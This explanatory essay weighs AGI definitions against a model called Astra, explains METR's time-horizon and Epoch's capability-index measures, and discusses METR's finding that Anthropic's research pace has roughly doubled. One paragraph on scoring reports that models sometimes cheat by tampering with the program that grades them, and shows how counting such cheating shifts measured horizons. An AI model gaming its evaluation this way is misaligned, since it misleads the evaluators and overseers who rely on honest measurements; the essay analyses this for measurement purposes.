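These scores are older than Astra, but its other results give some idea of how it would do. It would gain nothing over GPT-5 in mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very advanced mathematics, but the definition sensibly gives no extra credit for this, because a well-educated adult can't solve those problems.

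Astra would probably score higher in on-the-spot reasoning, and perhaps in memory retrieval. GPT-5 lost marks for retrieval because it *hallucinated*, or stated false things as facts. According to The Next Web, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate on its knowledge test fell from 92 percent for Sol to 51 percent for Astra, which is still high.

The harder problem is storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call ways of hiding a weakness with a strength "capability contortions". For example, a model might keep a very long conversation in its context because it can't learn anything lasting from it. The Provider Adapter's preserved reasoning and condensed conversations look like such contortions. They helped Astra get a nearly perfect score on the games, but under this definition they would earn it little credit for long-term memory. A model with no credit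 in that area can score at most 90 percent overall.

The definition counts gaps in ability against a system, which is its main advantage over a single test. But it gives odder results when applied to people. A well-educated deaf adult would lose most or all of the 10 percent for hearing, and nobody should conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) paraphrases this as *all* such work, and The Next Web gives another OpenAI definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". These definitions are not equivalent, because a system could outperform people at most jobs and still do some very badly, and being smart is not the same as being able to do a job.

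Even "most" is a hard standard to meet, because economically valuable work includes nursing, building and cooking, which involve physical tasks that Astra can't do. A more lenient interpretation would count only work done at a computer, but the evidence on Astra's performance there is mixed.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. The announcement gives no human scores for either test, so these scores can't show that Astra outperforms people. GDPval would be more relevant because its experts compare an AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

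Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than Sol on long knowledge-work tasks but worse, by about the same margin, on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. Both models scored 61 on the firm's general index at the time.

Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, only more slowly. Speed can be enough to outperform someone in a job. But if he still has to decide what to do and check the results, Astra is not highly autonomous.

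The reported agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's profits, like the translator's income in Brock's example, could collapse because of a cheaper rival even if Astra did the same work as before, though this test looks easier to apply because accountants can count profits. A revised agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel can ignore the price of a rival's model, but its members still have to agree on what counts as AGI.

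### Most cognitive tasks

Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Google DeepMind's definition as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". It doesn't include economic value or physical tasks. The difficulty is deciding how to count cognitive tasks.

Suppose the list consists of arithmetic, translation, essay writing, making sense of a cluttered room, and remembering for a month how a colleague likes things done. An AI that matches people at the first three passes by three to two. If someone then splits making sense of a room into three tasks (recognising objects, judging distances and working out what is behind what), the same AI fails by four to three.

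The definition also doesn't specify which humans to compare the AI with. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed grades instead of a single threshold. A "competent" AI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult over a wide range of tasks, and an "expert" one at least as well as the top tenth. The paper graded the chatbots of the time as "emerging", roughly level with an unskilled person. Astra is clearly better than those chatbots, but its grade still depends on which tasks are included.

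Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from level of ability. He tells Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, though barely articulate, were general because people could ask them to do almost anything. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. By this definition Astra qualifies, but so did much weaker models years earlier. Brockman would then be right that AGI is here but wrong to link its arrival to Astra.

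### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a better list of tasks wouldn't solve the problem. They reject what they call the linear model, in which AI moves along a single line from narrow AI to human level and then to superintelligence. To place a system on that line, one would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, test the system on all of them and combine the results into one number. They argue that for any "Model X" for calculating this number, there will be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

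GPT-5's score in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues depends heavily on how its abilities are weighted. It scores 57 percent with equal weights, 90 percent if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning count, and about 28 percent if only vision, speed, and storing and retrieving memories count. Someone who wants help with an essay might reasonably favor something like the first group of abilities, while someone who wants a receptionist might favor something like the second.

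But GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten areas, so no choice of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. The weights matter when each side is better at something, as with Astra and a person. The argument therefore works better against the claim that Astra has reached *the* human level than against the claim that one model is more capable than another.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that hardly any person would have. They draw two lessons from this:

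- A silly mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. Some image classifiers fail on pictures that any person would recognise, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they are stupid.
- Success at a test does not show that an AI has the other abilities that usually go with it in people. A person who learned all 55 games as quickly as Astra could probably also learn an office job. We can't assume that of Astra, because we know the connection only from people.

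The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and suggests adapting those that psychologists use on babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's faces and posture for a sign that it had reached the right answer.

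### A word of praise?

In his interview with Arnold, Crane also rejects a single scale, but his reason is that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "rational" or "moral". Whether a person thinks or acts intelligently depends on the context. Someone who is poor at mathematics may be very perceptive about other people, which is a kind of intelligence too. Scientists can study particular cognitive capacities, but Crane thinks that "intelligence in general" has no hidden nature for them to discover. He concludes that there is no scale with Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and therefore no superintelligence and no singularity.

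This is a good reason not to treat "Is Astra really AGI?" as a question about a hidden fact. But people can still rank things using evaluative words once they agree on what they are looking for, as judges do with divers and employers do with applicants.

Crane's conclusion about the singularity doesn't follow either, because Chalmers's version of the argument needs only a capacity such as programming ability.

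### The case that it is already here

Seven months before Astra's release, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They said that people who deny this often set standards no human could meet. In their view, general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either, and it does not require thinking the way humans do.

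Chen and colleagues then point to what the models can do. In one version of the Turing test, judges who chatted with both a person and a machine took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Language models had also solved problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. We infer that other people are intelligent from how they talk and what they can do, so Chen and colleagues think we should draw the same conclusion about machines.

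They are right that a human-level standard should be one that ordinary people can meet. Their inference is weaker, because it relies on the kind of link between abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn about. We can safely assume that a stranger who talks well about physics will remember the conversation next week, but GPT-5 could talk about physics and still scored zero for storing long-term memories. Showing that a machine has a broad range of abilities therefore requires direct evidence of each one.

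Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their claim is about models that came before Astra, so it doesn't support Brockman's view that Astra was the turning point.

### General or human-level?

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general" itself. In December 2025 he said there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people don't notice the problems they cannot imagine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that no finite system can be good at everything, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

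LeCun replied with a calculation. About a million nerve fibres lead from the eye to the brain. If each is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. These patterns can be sorted into two groups in 2^(2^1,000,000) ways, and the brain has far too few connections to implement more than a vanishingly small fraction of them.

The arithmetic is right, but the argument has the same weakness as Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem. Nearly all of those ways of sorting are random, and nobody needs to see the world that way. The calculation shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already accepted.

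LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. The remaining disagreement is about machines, as LeCun does not expect language models to reach the human level, while Hassabis is much more optimistic about systems that build on them.

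The same method helps with Brockman's claim. Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman admitted AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". A supporter and a sceptic could predict how Astra would do in an unfamiliar office job, with the same instructions and software as a new employee, instead of arguing over whether it counts as AGI. If both expect it to write excellent reports on Monday but need the same correction again on Friday, they disagree only about what to call it. If only one of them expects it to learn from the correction, they can test that by giving it the job.

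## Capability index and time horizon: is AI growth steady or exponential?

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten areas of the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, so AI models clearly became more capable between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of GPT-5 in August 2025. It is harder to say how much more capable they became, or whether progress sped up. By one well-known measure, the *time horizon*, GPT-5 can handle tasks 61 times as long as GPT-4 could. By another, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. The growth looks explosive by the first measure and modest by the second.

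### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as a way to express what models can do in terms of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. The current set has 228.
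2. Pay skilled professionals to do them, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.
3. Give the AI model six attempts at each task.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

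The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the AI usually finishes much sooner. It is also an average over very uneven results. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes on an older set of tasks. Among the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How Epoch builds its index

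Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, doesn't time anybody. Its index combines models' scores on many benchmarks, and its only data are those scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

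A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change with capability around that point. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates all of them together. This lets it compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark. A newer one scores 90 percent on that benchmark and 50 percent on a hard one, and the newest scores 90 percent on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, a model needs 11 more points of capability to go from 50 to 90 percent, so the newest model is 22 points ahead of the old one.

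The formula contains only differences, so it doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch fixes both by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

Like *g*, the index assumes that one general ability accounts for most of the differences in scores. This simplification is reasonable for comparing language models with each other, but less so for comparing them with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so a single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty can't fit both humans and AI.

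### The same progress in two units

METR's January 2026 table gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a rounded figure of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, a model between the two. The index values come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
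| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150.0 |

In the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew by less than 2 minutes a month. In the next eight months it grew by about 22 minutes a month, more than 12 times as fast. The index's growth sped up only slightly between the same two periods, from 0.8 points a month to 1.0.

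The two measures are consistent if the time horizon is counted in doublings instead of minutes. The horizon rose 61-fold, from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is about 5.9 doublings. The index rose by 24.2 points over the same period, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4 points. If that ratio holds, the horizon grows exponentially when the index rises steadily.

The number of index points per doubling of the time horizon is a rough estimate. Epoch AI put it at about 5 when it launched the index. The 90 percent interval for GPT-4's score, 114.6 to 132.7, is by itself wide enough to allow 3 to 6 points per doubling. METR also corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, and Lee's rounded time horizons from April, 4 minutes and 3 hours, give 4.4 points per doubling.

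The two measures are compatible because both use the same kind of curve for the chance of success. In Epoch's formula, that chance depends on capability minus difficulty, and in METR's it depends on the logarithm of the model's horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. Epoch's index therefore corresponds to the logarithm of METR's horizon, and if METR published that logarithm, its graph would look as steady as Epoch's.

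Epoch could equally well publish a number that grows exponentially. Let K be a model's strength, defined as 2^(capability/4), and let L be the same for a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch's formula then becomes

*expected score = K^a / (K^a + L^a)*

where *a* is about 5.8 times the slope. It predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, but GPT-5's strength is now 66 times GPT-4's. If we let strength double with every point instead of every four, GPT-5 is 19 million times as strong. No benchmark result could show which version is right, any more than chess games could decide between Hutter's two scales for the same program.

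Epoch says absolute values on the index are meaningless and only differences are supposed to be comparable. A 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, in the sense that it multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-4 scores 125.8, but dividing the two doesn't show that GPT-5 is 19 percent more capable. If Epoch had set its two reference models to 30 and 50, GPT-5 would score 50 and GPT-4 25.8, and the same division would put GPT-5 94 percent ahead.

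Minutes do have a real zero, so it is meaningful to say that GPT-5's horizon is 61 times as long as GPT-4's. But the ratio compares task lengths, not abilities. A marathon is 422 times as long as a 100-metre race, but we wouldn't call a marathon runner 422 times as fit as someone who can only just run 100 metres.

### Are all doublings equal?

If every doubling of the time horizon were equally difficult, its logarithm would be a good measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this on the results of 26 AI systems. It estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time humans need to complete it, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rises steadily elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much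 easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 were in this easy stretch. The table shows about 4.7 index points per doubling before o1 and 3.2 after it, although we would expect the easier, early doublings to correspond to fewer points. The uncertainty in GPT-4's score is large enough that it could explain this mismatch, and the index also covers many subjects besides software. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat 4 points per doubling as a fixed rate.

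Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, treating these times in several different ways. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The growth rate depends on the ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies them all by the same factor cancels out. The error would not cancel if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they are.

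### What counts as success

Succeeding in half of all attempts is a low standard for most jobs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the 50 percent level arbitrary and says the main problem with such models is reliability. GPT-5's time horizon on the older tasks falls from 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent to 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Extending the same curve gives about 4 minutes at 95 percent and half a minute at 99 percent. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

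The choice of success threshold makes less difference to the growth rate. If all models had equally steep curves, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both would double equally often. METR finds that the two trends are very similar over the years, but they can diverge from one model to the next. From o3, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2025, to GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter. Marcus's objection is therefore a good reply to the claim that a model can do a two-hour job, but a weaker reply to the claim that horizons have grown exponentially.

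The evaluator also has to decide what to do when a model cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR looks for such attempts with software and human reviewers, and rescores them. To see how much this could matter, take ten tasks that each take a person four hours. (The numbers are invented.) A model solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, these results imply three very different horizons:

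| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | 2.4 hours |
| Leave those tasks out | 57% | 5.7 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | 11 hours |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure makes sense to someone who wants the work done, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, how cheating is counted would also affect the trend.

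METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a computer scores it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that growth is also slower on real work. He writes that the length of the tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they provide evidence about real work, which METR's main chart does not.

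METR has begun to test less tidy tasks itself and published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities still improve exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did.

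### Sudden jumps and flat tops

A third common measure is the percentage of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. It can't rise above 100, so any model that keeps improving will eventually seem to stop. Suppose the best model gains 8 index points every year, and each 4 points doubles its horizon. Epoch's formula gives its expected score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and a slope of 0.21:

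| Year | Index | Horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 10 minutes | 4% |
| 2 | 138 | 40 minutes | 17% |
| 3 | 146 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 53% |
| 4 | 154 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 86% |
| 5 | 162 | 42 hours 40 minutes | 97% |

Scores on the benchmark rise slowly, then jump, then level off, even though the index rises at a steady pace. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to level off within one to three years, which is why Epoch combines easy and hard ones.

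The scoring method can also make steady improvement look like a sudden leap in ability. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the metric. If a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right half the time, it will get the full number right about once in a thousand attempts. When its accuracy per digit rises to 70, 90 and 99 percent, its accuracy on the full number rises to about 3, 35 and 90 percent.

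They checked this on arithmetic problems with models of the GPT-3 family. The jumps appeared when only exact answers counted, but mostly vanished when partly correct answers earned partial credit. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one for exact answers and one for multiple-choice questions. They also chose metrics that made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

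Wei answered that people often care about the exact answer. A bank can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct, so a jump in exact answers can be a jump in usefulness even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on several tests, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain threshold, and then improved, even when the metric gave partial credit. So the metric explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them.

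### Altman's logarithm

Brock criticised Altman's remark in *Three Observations* (2025) about the logarithm of resources because it lacked a unit of intelligence. The capability index and the time horizon show how much the choice of unit affects whether AI growth appears steady or exponential.

On Epoch's index, the remark is roughly plausible, because the index has risen fairly steadily while developers have multiplied their resources. With the time horizon as the unit, it is wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's figures of January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power also grows about tenfold a year. If both are right, the horizon has lately grown in proportion to this resource, not to its logarithm. (Without the better algorithms that their estimate includes, resources grew more slowly, and the horizon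 outpaced them.)

Altman supports his claim by appealing to *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how models improve with more resources. The best-known ones predict a model's error in guessing the next piece of text. In the law Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times as much computing power reduces this error by about 11 percent. An error of 100 would fall to 89, then 79, then 71. These steps get slightly smaller, so even the error does not follow the logarithm exactly, and nobody has shown how to convert it into intelligence.

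His other two observations are easier to state without a unit of intelligence. One is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. We can check this just by finding a cheaper model that does as well as an older one on some set of tasks.

The other is that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows super-exponentially. Combined with the logarithm, this means that each tenfold increase in resources multiplies the value to society by a larger factor than the last one did. This restated claim doesn't involve intelligence, and economists could test it if they could measure the value well. Altman uses it to explain why he expects exponentially growing investment to continue, but he gives no data for it. It is also much stronger than the remark about the logarithm, which investors could accept while expecting their returns to shrink.

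### What doesn't depend on the unit

Changing the unit can't change the order of models on a single measure. GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 whether one counts minutes, doublings or points. But different measures may rank models differently because they use different tasks. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with overlapping intervals. On METR's chart, GPT-5.2 led until Claude Opus 4.6 overtook it in February 2026.

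The choice of unit can explain a curve more easily than a sharp change of trend. Switching from points to minutes bends a straight line into a smooth curve, but it doesn't create a sudden change of slope at a particular date. For that, the scale would have to stretch abruptly at exactly the level the best models had reached at that time. If measures based on different tasks all show a sudden change at about the same time, it would be a strange coincidence for all their scales to stretch at just that point.

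Epoch finds something like this in 2024. The best score on its index rose 90 percent faster after April of that year, and METR's horizon grew about 40 percent faster after October. The size and date of the acceleration differ between the two measures, but both show one. The uneven difficulty that Fithian found doesn't explain the acceleration either. By the end of 2024, o1 had already passed the easy stretch below 30 minutes, so uneven difficulty should have slowed progress on METR's chart.

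Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This training works best when a computer can check the answer. Most of METR's tasks and many benchmarks can also be checked by computer, so the two measures aren't fully independent. They are good evidence that progress on checkable tasks sped up, but weaker evidence about work that requires judgement.

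It is harder to tell from these measures whether the trend changed again in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but Lee reports that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings, or about 15 index points. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, in The Decoder, reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Marcus cites a graph by Naam on which Mythos was not far from the trend of Epoch's index. The strongest evidence of a new acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal scores. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that they have risen about twice as steeply since October 2025.

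## Anthropic's doubled pace in 2026: has an intelligence explosion begun?

The evidence about Anthropic's internal scores comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because the models now help with the research. Some readers took this as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close or had already begun, while others thought it was normal for a company to use its own product to make the next one.

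They often mean different things by an explosion. At least four definitions are in use:

- AI contributes to its own improvement.
- The rate of progress passes a set threshold.
- Each gain produces a larger next gain.
- The wider world changes very fast.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and headcount, and internal surveys. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

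The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges the current pace to be around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times.

This judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", meaning those that a program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

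The figure also depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', or because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. In the second case, part of the apparent acceleration is not real. If the models of 2024 and 2025 improved a third faster than their scores did, the 1.9 falls to about 1.4.

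METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI. It confidently rules out one rival explanation, that the computing power used for training has grown faster. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but steady growth in it can explain only steady progress. If a company gains 10 index points a year by tripling its computing power every year, further tripling should keep adding about 10 points a year, and something else has to explain a gain of 19.

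Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might also have caused the acceleration. Rodriguez says that these may have started it but that they can't explain why it has lasted. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

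The public can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

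METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions are no reason to suspect that Anthropic dictated those conclusions. But METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about it. The acceleration in benchmark scores is therefore better supported than the claim about its cause, for which readers mostly have to trust METR.

### What changed after August

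Anthropic had given lower figures a few months earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. In September, the system card (a technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7. A few days before METR's report came out, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

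That definition did not change in the meantime. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises it from the policy in force since July. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must plausibly be due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, listed as Models 2, 3 and 4 in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Adding newer models to the graph raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who sees only the public models could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

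How Anthropic described the evidence also explains some of the difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's threshold.

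The figures also measure different things. The August statement compared research with AI to the same research without it, while METR's main figure compares the present pace with an earlier one. If the earlier pace is 1, the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. Someone who accepts METR's central estimates can therefore say that the pace of progress has doubled and also that AI has not doubled it.

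It isn't clear which of these Anthropic's threshold requires, because a doubling that is 80 percent due to AI may or may not count as "plausibly attributable" to it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own verdict.

### AI that helps to build AI

If an explosion only requires AI to contribute to its own improvement, it began long before 2026. Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI, explains why in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He distinguishes two kinds of recursion:

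- In *weak recursion*, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways.
- In *strong recursion*, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. Ball says that this has never happened. Even human beings don't design better brains for their children.

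AI researchers have used AI in their work for years, and Intel uses computers to design chips. Both are examples of weak recursion. A definition of an intelligence explosion that includes them would also include the Iron Age, when people used iron tools to make other tools.

Ball considers METR's report good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. He suspects that human researchers, working towards goals set by managers, usually specify the "well-specified tasks". METR's interviews support him, since staff said the acceleration comes mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. But METR also saw signs that autonomous work will soon contribute more.

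Ball's distinction helps more with deciding who is in control than with judging how fast progress is. If assistants made researchers productive enough, progress could become extremely fast while people still chose every goal. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than anyone has seen. In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

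The two kinds may also be hard to tell apart in practice. A researcher might ask a model to fix one program, then to run a week of experiments, and eventually to make the next model better at mathematics. A person specifies the task each time, but in the last case the model does nearly all the planning.

Whether any of this is even *self*-improvement is debatable. An Anthropic model helps people train a different model, which then replaces it, rather than improving itself. If the "self" is Anthropic as a whole, with its staff, models and chips, then it does improve itself, but so does any firm that reinvests its profits in better equipment. This repeats the disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky about system boundaries on the scale of a single company. We can't predict from either description how soon the next model will arrive. For that we need to know how much of the work still has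 to wait for people, whom Anthropic can't copy or speed up as it can software.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

A threshold is easier to check, but someone has to choose it. Anthropic's is a doubling of its own progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, used a much higher one. It asked about the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. About half of those who answered thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

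METR's finding is far below the survey's threshold. METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure as high as threefold, but even that would fall short, and it covers one company's progress in AI rather than all technology.

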